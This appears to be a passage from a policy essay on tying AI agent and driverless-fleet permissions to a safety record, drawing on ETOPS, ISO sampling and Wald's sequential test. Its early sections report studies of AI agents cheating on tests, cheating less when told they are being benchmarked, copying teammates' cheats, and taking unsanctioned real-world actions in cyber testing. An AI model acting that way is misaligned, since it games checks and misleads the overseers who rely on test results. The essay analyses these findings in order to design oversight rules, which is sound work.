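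Differences this large are a good reason to choose one model over another, but the rates don't predict how often an agent will cheat for a particular customer. A model that cheated in 20 percent of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would average 0.8 percent, but a customer whose work resembled that scenario should expect a rate closer to 20 percent.

A good record with one model also doesn't show that its successor will behave well. Gray Swan lists five models released between 10 and 18 November alone. Two of them, Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Gemini 4 Neon, came out six days apart but cheated in 18.6 and 8.0 percent of runs, respectively.

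Even an unchanged model can cheat at very different rates on different tests. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) found that Opus 5.5 cheated in about 30 percent of runs on a benchmark still in development, over seven times its Gray Swan rate. In one scenario designed to tempt the agent to cheat, Fable 5.2 did so in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the instructions began with a statement that the task was part of a benchmark. The same statement lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 percent. peralice did the work in a couple of days and describes the results as very tentative.

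If these results hold up, a developer whose tests are easy to recognise could underestimate cheating by a factor of about five. Replaying real users' tasks, without marking them as tests, would give a better estimate. Telling an agent that real systems are simulated is also dangerous. In the four cybersecurity incidents, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet.

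Safeguards and tools can matter as much as the model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of AISI's 43 test runs (21 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 10 to 36 percent). AISI had deliberately enabled internet access and run the model without the cybersecurity safeguards used for general release. The rate is therefore a poor estimate for ordinary users, but it should concern anyone planning to remove those safeguards.

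### When agents copy each other

A developer who runs many agents together can't assume that they fail independently. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that they could pass only by breaking an explicit rule. An honest agent could fail the test or report the fault.

When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94 percent of agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted went on to cheat, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. Vaid also planted one cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. The share of agents cheating on the first problem rose from 11 to 30 percent in three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the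 rest.

Suppose 100 teams, each with 16 agents, finish a task without any cheating. If all 1,600 agents acted independently, the upper bound on the cheating rate would be about one in 530 agents. But if one agent's cheating leads 94 percent of its teammates to follow, the record contains only 100 independent trials, one per team. Up to 3 percent of teams could then have cheating, with about 15 cheating agents in each, so the true rate per agent could be 15 times the first bound.

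An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34 percent of the agents that then saw them still cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better. When one teammate had cheated and the record didn't mark the cheat as accepted, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after two. Once the system had accepted a cheat, 82 percent still cheated after a warning.

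Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and 14 of the 17 experiments used a single OpenAI model. Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. On a second problem in the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. So the 94 percent can't be applied to other models and tasks, but it shows that tests of single agents can miss most of the risk in a team.

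Small changes in instructions also mattered. Among agents with no cheat to copy, 4 of 68 cheated without a sentence saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, and 30 of 68 cheated with it. Kouremetis found that stern instructions cut cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 percent on average but increased it for four models. A developer should therefore log the instructions, tools and team arrangement along with the model version, and treat a change in any of them as a possible break in the record.

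### How users loosen their own oversight

Users often relax oversight before any developer or regulator decides to. Anthropic studied millions of interactions with its models, including those in its coding agent, Claude Code. According to jc-aiwiki's summary of the study, use of automatic approval rose from about 20 percent among new users to over 40 percent among those with at least 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at a rate of about 9 percent compared with 5 percent for newer users. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes these users as no longer approving each step but intervening when something looks unusual.

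Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile for how long the agent worked independently rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the median stayed at about 45 seconds. An average over all uses would hardly show this change, even though the users who let the agent work longest were giving it much more time to make mistakes.

It is unclear whether this trust followed reliability, because none of these figures measures how often the agent was wrong. The increase was smooth across model releases, which suggests that users weren't responding to measured improvements in each new model. Anthropic's explanation is that the models could already handle more independence than people gave them. The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of the study, suggests "a steady accumulation of trust" but adds that users may just be changing default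 settings to suit themselves. Selection could also explain part of the pattern, since people who had bad experiences may have stopped using the agent before their 750th session.

Keeping every approval step isn't necessarily safer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Auto mode lets the agent work without asking each time, and the company has since made it the default on several plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97 percent of permission requests, and that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure the company tested.

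The 97 percent figure alone is weak evidence, because nearly all the requests may have been harmless. The comparison with manual review is much better evidence, since it tests the actual change, as the MASAI trial did. But Anthropic ran the comparison on its own product and benefits when people use the agent more. An outside test with planted dangerous commands would be more convincing.

### What a developer could justify loosening

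Suppose an outside tester plants 200 dangerous commands in realistic coding work. Users who approve each step stop 120 of them, and an automatic check stops 170. That would justify replacing step-by-step approval with the automatic check for the agent version and type of work tested, but not giving the agent more powerful tools. If one command in 10,000 is dangerous and the agent runs a million a day, the automatic check would still let through about 15 dangerous ones a day. This may be tolerable if the agent works on a restorable copy of the code, but not if it can delete the only copy of a customer's data.

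| Proposed change | Evidence that could justify it |
|---|---|
| Fewer approvals for reversible actions | A direct comparison with human review, using planted failures |
| More tasks of the same kind | Audited results from the current version, followed by expansion in stages |
| Access to live websites | Monitoring that catches planted failures, and trials on copies of websites |
| Agents working in teams | Tests of whole teams, including some with a planted cheater |
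| Less logging | None of the evidence above, because all of it depends on logs |

The current evidence best supports the first two changes. A low cheating rate on Gray Swan's test is a reason to choose a model for a trial, but the developer still needs results from its own tasks before reducing review. For live websites, a developer could restore access in stages, first allowing the model to read pages on an approved list. Permission to submit forms should come later and require separate evidence, because reading a million pages without incident would not have shown that Claude might invent a murder tip.

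## Writing the rule for loosening, holding and tightening the bar

An operator with a good record will ask for wider permission even if no one has decided how good the record must be. If the regulator sets the requirement only then, the operator's own figures are likely to influence it. Factories, airlines and nuclear plants work under rules that state in advance what record earns a permission and what failure ends it.

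### Rules that already tie permission to a record

Factory customers often test only a sample from each batch, or lot, they receive. ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026) is the latest edition of the international standard for such sampling. Every producer starts on normal inspection. Under the simplest plans, according to Instron's *Acceptance Sampling*, each accepted lot adds two points to a "switching score", and a rejected lot resets it to zero. After 15 accepted lots in a row, the score reaches 30, and the customer may switch to smaller samples if production is steady and the responsible authority approves.

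A producer can lose the smaller samples of reduced inspection much faster than it can earn them. The chart in SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* shows that one rejected lot ends reduced inspection. Two rejections within five lots bring tightened inspection, which lasts until five lots in a row pass. A producer whose lots each have a 99 percent chance of acceptance has an 86 percent chance of earning reduced inspection with its first 15 lots. If each lot's chance is 90 percent, that falls to 21 percent.

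Airlines face a similar rule for twin-engine aircraft, which in the US must normally stay within 60 minutes' flying time of an airport, measured on one engine, so they can land if the other stops. The Federal Aviation Administration's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) describes how the agency allowed longer times as engines became more reliable: 75 minutes in the Caribbean in 1977, 120 minutes in 1985, 180 in 1988 and more than 180 under the 2007 rule.

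Each wider permission requires a better record. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)* gives the limits in the second column below for aircraft types with at least 250,000 engine-hours of service worldwide. The last column assumes that the two engines fail independently and that the aircraft is always at its maximum distance from an airport.

| Permitted distance from an airport | Highest shutdown rate per 1,000 engine-hours | Expected loss of both engines, per billion flight hours |
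|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 0.05 | 10 |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 | 2.4 |
| 330 minutes | 0.01 | 1.1 |

The permitted distance nearly triples from the top row to the bottom, yet the risk of losing both engines falls to about a ninth. The rule also seems to have made engines more reliable, because manufacturers had to fix the causes of shutdowns to keep the world fleet's shutdown rate under the limit. These flights grew worldwide from under 1,000 a month in 1985 to over 1,000 a day in 2004, while the shutdown rate fell by more than half, to a level the FAA had once thought impossible.

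An approval can rest on weak statistics. Five shutdowns in 250,000 engine-hours just meet the limit of 0.02 per 1,000 hours, but the 95 percent upper bound is 0.042, about twice the limit. The FAA makes up for this by examining the causes of past shutdowns and listing the fixes each aircraft must have. It also accepts design evidence in place of a service record. It created a route under which Boeing's 777 could qualify through heavier testing and proof that the aircraft lacked the faults of earlier ones.

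US nuclear plants with good test results can test their containment less often. The containment is the sealed structure meant to keep radioactive material in after an accident. Plants originally had to pressurise the whole structure and measure leakage three times every ten years. Since 1995 they have been able to choose a schedule based on past results instead, and *Appendix J to Part 50* still includes both options. Under an industry guideline that Butler (2007) submitted to the regulator, the main condition for waiting 15 years between tests is two successful tests in a row. A plant that fails must find the cause, pass a new test before restarting and pass another within 48 months.

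Two passes alone prove very little, since a containment with a 50% chance of failing each test would pass both a quarter of the time. The case for fewer tests rests mainly on risk studies, which found that leakage adds little to the danger from a reactor accident, and on separate valve and seal tests, which find nearly all leaks. Kauffman (2002), in *Regulatory Effectiveness Assessment of Option B of Appendix J*, found that every operating plant had adopted at least part of the new schedule and that the trend in valve failures had not changed significantly. But he called the failure data "very limited" and expected plants to take longer to discover a degraded containment.

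### What AI systems lack

These rules work under conditions that many AI systems don't meet.

| Condition in the older industries | Common situation with AI |
|---|---|
| The product stays the same, and ISO treats each production process separately | Developers release new versions every few weeks or months |
| Failures are obvious, like a stopped engine | Nobody may notice a missed tumour or an agent's wrong action |
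| A fairly common, survivable failure has a known link to the disaster | The link between near misses and deaths is mostly assumed |
| Manufacturers track failures and hours for the whole world fleet | Many operators don't publish how much their systems are used |
| Other checks continue when one is relaxed | The relaxed check may be the only one |

A regulator can require usage data and can often keep a second check, but it is harder to establish how the rate of common failures relates to the risk of disaster. A twin-engine aircraft loses all thrust only if both engines shut down, so halving the shutdown rate cuts that risk to a quarter if the engines fail independently. But nobody can yet calculate how many deaths a driverless fleet avoids by halving its hard braking.

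Even in aviation, a good engine shutdown rate can fail to justify a long diversion limit. In April 2018 the FAA cut the limit from 330 to 140 minutes for some Boeing 787s with certain Rolls-Royce engines, as AIN's *FAA To Lower ETOPS Limits on Some Rolls-powered 787s* (2018) reported. According to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018), some compressor blades could vibrate and crack at high thrust. When one engine stops, the pilots run the other at high thrust for the whole diversion, so the first failure makes a second more likely. Because the engines were no longer independent, a good shutdown rate couldn't make the longer routes safe. The FAA made the order effective on the day of publication, without first inviting comments.

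### Why repeated checks need a stricter test

Suppose a permit lets an operator expand once the 95 percent upper bound on its death rate is no higher than the human rate. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers has a 5 percent chance of passing at the mileage required with no deaths. If the operator can try again at the longer mileages required with one, two, three and four deaths, the fleet's overall chance of passing rises to about 12 percent. With no limit on attempts, it would eventually pass.

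Sequential tests solve this by setting a rule, before the first mile is driven, for every point at which the test could stop. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the best-known one during the Second World War to reduce the cost of testing munitions. It compares two specific claims about the failure rate. For a driverless fleet, one claim could be that serious-injury crashes happen at the benchmark rate, and the other that they happen at half that rate.

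Let E be the number of crashes human drivers would have had over the same miles, and N the number the fleet has had. The record is

e^(E/2) / 2^N

times as likely if the fleet crashes at half the benchmark rate as it is if the fleet crashes at the benchmark rate. More miles raise this ratio, and each crash halves it.

The regulator then chooses two error rates. Here it accepts a 5 percent chance of loosening the bar for a fleet at the benchmark, and a 10 percent chance of refusing a fleet that is twice as safe. Wald's rule is to loosen when the ratio reaches 0.90/0.05, or 18, and to refuse when it falls to 0.10/0.95, or about 0.105. Taking logarithms gives

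- loosen when E ≥ 5.8 + 1.4 × N
- refuse when E ≤ 1.4 × N − 4.5
- otherwise hold the bar where it is and keep collecting data.

If the fleet has no crashes, it has to drive far enough that human drivers would be expected to have 5.8 over the same distance. Each crash the fleet has raises that number by 1.4. At the average benchmark for serious-injury crashes in Waymo's cities, about 0.21 per million miles, the required distance is roughly 27 million miles, plus 6.5 million for each crash.

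| Serious-injury crashes so far | Loosen after | Refuse if they all happen within |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 million miles | – |
| 1 | 34 million | – |
| 2 | 40 million | – |
| 3 | 46 million | – |
| 4 | 53 million | 5 million miles |
| 6 | 66 million | 18 million |
| 10 | 92 million | 44 million |

Based on its published counts, Waymo would have passed within 46 million miles. A fleet of 5,000 taxis, each driving 250 miles a day, could reach 27 million miles in about three weeks.

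At this benchmark, the 3/n rule would need only 14 million miles without a crash. Wald's test needs more, mostly because it lets the regulator check the record at any time and allows some crashes, but it usually reaches a decision sooner than a test of fixed length. A single check with the same error rates would require the regulator to wait for 119 million miles and allow up to 17 crashes. Wald's test takes an average of about 75 million miles for a fleet twice as safe as the benchmark, and about 31 million for one ten times as safe.

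The test is least helpful for fleets whose true rate lies between the two claims. A fleet that is 28 percent safer than the benchmark has slightly less than an even chance of passing, and its test will take about 100 million miles on average to reach a result. If the regulator thinks such a fleet deserves to expand, it should compare the benchmark with a rate closer to the benchmark and accept a longer test.

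### Checking at any time, in either direction

Wald's guarantee assumes that the test ends when the record reaches either line. Regulators may want to let the test continue, since an operator with a poor start might still have a good system. If they do, the chance of wrongly loosening the bar can rise to 1 in 18, or 5.6 percent. Raising the required ratio from 18 to 20 brings the limit back to 5 percent, however often anyone checks and whenever they stop. An operator with no crashes would then need 28 million miles instead of 27 million.

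Methods with this property are called "anytime-valid". Some produce a running upper bound on the failure rate that holds at all times simultaneously. This bound is looser than an ordinary one from the same data, but a regulator can publish it and update it daily without misleading anyone.

Vaccine-safety monitoring uses sequential tests to raise an alarm. In the United States, analysts check new vaccines weekly using medical records from several large health systems. They compare how many patients develop a particular illness after vaccination with how many they would expect. Their version of Wald's test doesn't require a guess at how much the vaccine might increase the risk, and it limits the total chance of a false alarm to 5 percent across all the planned checks. This monitoring found about twice as many fever-related seizures after a combined injection against measles, mumps, rubella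 and chickenpox as after separate injections. In 2008 the government's vaccine advisers stopped preferring the combined injection.

An alarm for a driverless fleet has to account for the fleet's earlier success. After 200 million good miles, the likelihood ratio is so high that the fleet could get much worse before new crashes brought the ratio down. The FAA avoids this by counting only the last 12 months, but that makes small fleets look erratic. In one FAA example, ten aircraft fly a total of 73,000 engine-hours a year, so a single shutdown puts them over the 0.01 limit for the next 12 months. Before revoking an airline's approval, the FAA therefore also considers the cause of each shutdown and whether the airline's corrections are working.

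Another solution is a running score that can't fall below zero. Each serious-injury crash adds one point, and the score falls gradually, by one point per 6.5 million miles driven. If it reaches four, the fleet has to shrink.

| Fleet's true crash rate | Average distance before the score reaches four |
|---|---|
| Half the benchmark | 490 million miles |
| Equal to the benchmark | 50 million miles |
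| Twice the benchmark | 15 million miles |

False alarms are rare, but detection is slow. A fleet whose serious-crash rate rose from half the benchmark to the full benchmark would have about 11 serious crashes before the alarm, instead of the roughly five it would have had at the old rate. Injury crashes of any severity are more than 17 times as common, so a score based on them detects a slip sooner. With one point removed per 370,000 miles and an alarm at eight points, it would detect the same rise in the injury-crash rate after about 7 million miles, without raising false alarms more often.

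### A complete rule for a driverless taxi service

The draft below applies these tests to a hypothetical service that starts with 100 cars. A regulator would have to adjust the numbers to fit the city and the safety case.

| Part of the rule | Draft |
|---|---|
| What loosens first | The number of cars, in conditions the fleet already drives in |
| Evidence for 300 cars | The fleet passes Wald's test on injury crashes in each condition |
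| Evidence for 900 cars | It also passes the test on serious-injury crashes over all its miles |
| Evidence for more than 900 | It passes a test of half the benchmark against a quarter |
| Reversal because of the rate | The fleet returns to its previous size within a week if either running score reaches its limit |
| Reversal because of a cause | The regulator restricts the affected operation the same day if an event disproves a listed safety assumption |
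| What resets the count | A major change to the driving software, the sensors or the level of remote support |
| Who decides | Outside analysts calculate, the regulator approves any loosening, and a duty official can tighten |
| What never lapses | Complete logs, mileage reports, incident reports and random audits |

Fleet size comes first because an increase is easy to reverse and the existing record is directly relevant to it. Each increase has to stay within the confidence horizon that Bishop and colleagues calculate, so that the evidence covers the larger fleet until the next review. Higher speeds and new weather conditions come later, each starting again with few cars. Cuts in remote staff should come last, after a trial that compares the old and new staffing under a simulated surge of requests.

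If the benchmark is 3.75 injury crashes per million miles, the test on injury crashes needs about 1.5 million miles, plus 370,000 for each crash. A hundred cars could drive that far in two months, but this would complete the test for a single condition only if they drove all those miles in it. If heavy rain accounted for 5 percent of the miles, collecting the evidence for it would take more than three years, and the operator would have to keep the cap on cars driving in heavy rain until then. Each condition also needs its own human benchmark.

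A fleet of 300 cars would need about a year to complete the serious-injury test if it had no crashes. The stricter test for fleets of more than 900 cars borrows from the airline rule, because a larger fleet can do more total harm at the same crash rate. This test requires about 54 million miles, plus 13 million for each crash. It gives an operator a reason to keep improving after beating the benchmark, without changing the crash rate the public has to tolerate from a small fleet.

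A refused operator keeps its present fleet unless a trigger for reversal applies. It can start a new count only after a change it can explain to the regulator, because otherwise it could repeat the same test until it passed.

The safety case should list each important assumption with an observation that would disprove it. For example, the operator may assume that remote staff answer within a minute, that cars stop for school buses, and that no single fault can stop more than 5 percent of the fleet. A single 50-minute wait for remote staff disproves the first assumption, even if the fleet has had few crashes. The list lets officials act on one such failure, whereas a rate trigger needs several. It also settles in advance what counts as serious, because officials who have to argue about that will act too slowly.

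The first response to a trigger can be milder than a complete shutdown. The post *No, you don't need to drive a billion miles* notes that suddenly disabling every car would strand customers. It suggests ordering cars to avoid the dangerous situation, and returning to safety drivers until the company has shown the problem is fixed. But a fleet whose results are far worse than its goal should come off the road quickly.

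A serious crash adds to the miles the operator must drive, but it doesn't reset the count to zero the way a rejected lot does in a factory. A reset would be far too harsh here, because even a fleet twice as safe as the benchmark has a serious crash about every 9 million miles and only a 6 percent chance of driving 27 million miles without one.

If every update reset the count, 100 cars with fortnightly updates would drive only 350,000 miles on each version and could never pass the injury test. The count should therefore continue after minor changes, such as map corrections, if they pass tests agreed beforehand. Someone outside the company should classify each update as minor or major before its release. After a major change, the fleet can stay at its present size if the new version passes those same tests, but it can't grow until that version has passed the injury test on its own.

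Loosening the bar needs more people to agree than tightening it does, because a mistaken restriction usually does less harm than a mistaken expansion. The duty official's restriction takes effect at once and lasts until the regulator reviews it, perhaps within ten days. The operator supplies the data but doesn't decide which crashes count. In a company that regulates its own AI agent, the official should work outside the team that sells the agent.

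The same test works for medical tools and agents if exposure is measured in checked cases. With a benchmark of one serious error per 1,000 cases, the hospital or company needs about 5,800 checked cases if there are no serious errors, and 1,400 more for each one that occurs. For cancer screening, a case counts as checked only once enough time has passed for a missed cancer to appear.

### How the rule can fail

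Loosening the bar can hide the evidence that would justify tightening it again. A hospital that cuts its second readings from every scan to one in ten might see its known errors fall from 30 to three, even though the tool is no better. Dividing errors by the number of scans checked corrects the rate, but the hospital will still take longer to notice if the tool gets worse. Testing containment less often causes a similar delay. If a leak that only the full test can find starts at a random time, it goes undetected for an average of 20 months with three tests in ten years, and 90 months with one test every 15 years. Plants can accept this because serious leaks of that kind are rare and other inspections continue, but a hospital that has dropped its only second reading has no other check to catch the tool's errors.

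Reviewers doing the remaining checks can also lose concentration. A clinician who reviews 50 outputs a day from a tool that makes one error per 1,000 will see about one error a month, and could easily start approving everything. If the hospital adds one planted error a day, the clinician has a reason to keep looking and the hospital learns how many errors its reviewers miss. The hospital has to remove the planted errors before they reach a patient's record and exclude them from the tool's error count.

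A rule that rewards a low count also gives operators a reason to report fewer failures. When the FAA proposed its 2007 rule, many of the comments were requests to count fewer shutdowns or soften the consequences of a high rate, though some of those requests may have been justified. An operator with a fleet at the benchmark could make it look twice as safe by leaving out half its serious crashes, and would then have about a 90 percent chance of passing Wald's test. Regulators can reduce the temptation by not adding points for near misses that operators report promptly, and by suspending the count of any operator that conceals a crash.

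Driving where crashes are less likely has the same effect on the results as hiding crashes. On streets where human drivers crash half as often as the benchmark assumes, a fleet no safer than those drivers would also have about a 90 percent chance of passing. Counting each condition separately prevents the crudest version of this, but an operator can still choose the quietest streets within a category or take its cars off the road whenever a storm is forecast. Avoiding storms may be the right decision for safety, so the rule shouldn't penalize it, but the operator earns no credit for driving in storms. The regulator should also check that the benchmark matches the streets and hours in the mileage logs.

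Finally, a permission can be very hard to regain. Cruise never resumed its driverless taxi service after California suspended its permits, and General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024. Cruise's false report makes its case unusual, but other operators will have noticed the outcome. If any suspension could end a company, operators will fight every trigger and officials will hesitate to use one. The nuclear rule handles this better because the operator of a plant that fails knows in advance how to earn back the longer interval. A taxi permit could let the fleet return to its earlier size after the operator fixes the cause, an outside engineer confirms the fix, and a smaller fleet passes the injury test again.

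Safeguards can be just as hard to bring back. An operator that has dismissed its safety drivers can't return to supervised driving within a week, and a hospital that has lost half its radiologists can't restore double reading. The rule should therefore require operators to keep enough trained people to go back one stage, and to prove they can do so in an unannounced drill each year. Keeping these people reduces the savings that made loosening attractive, so operators will probably object to this requirement more than to any of the statistics.
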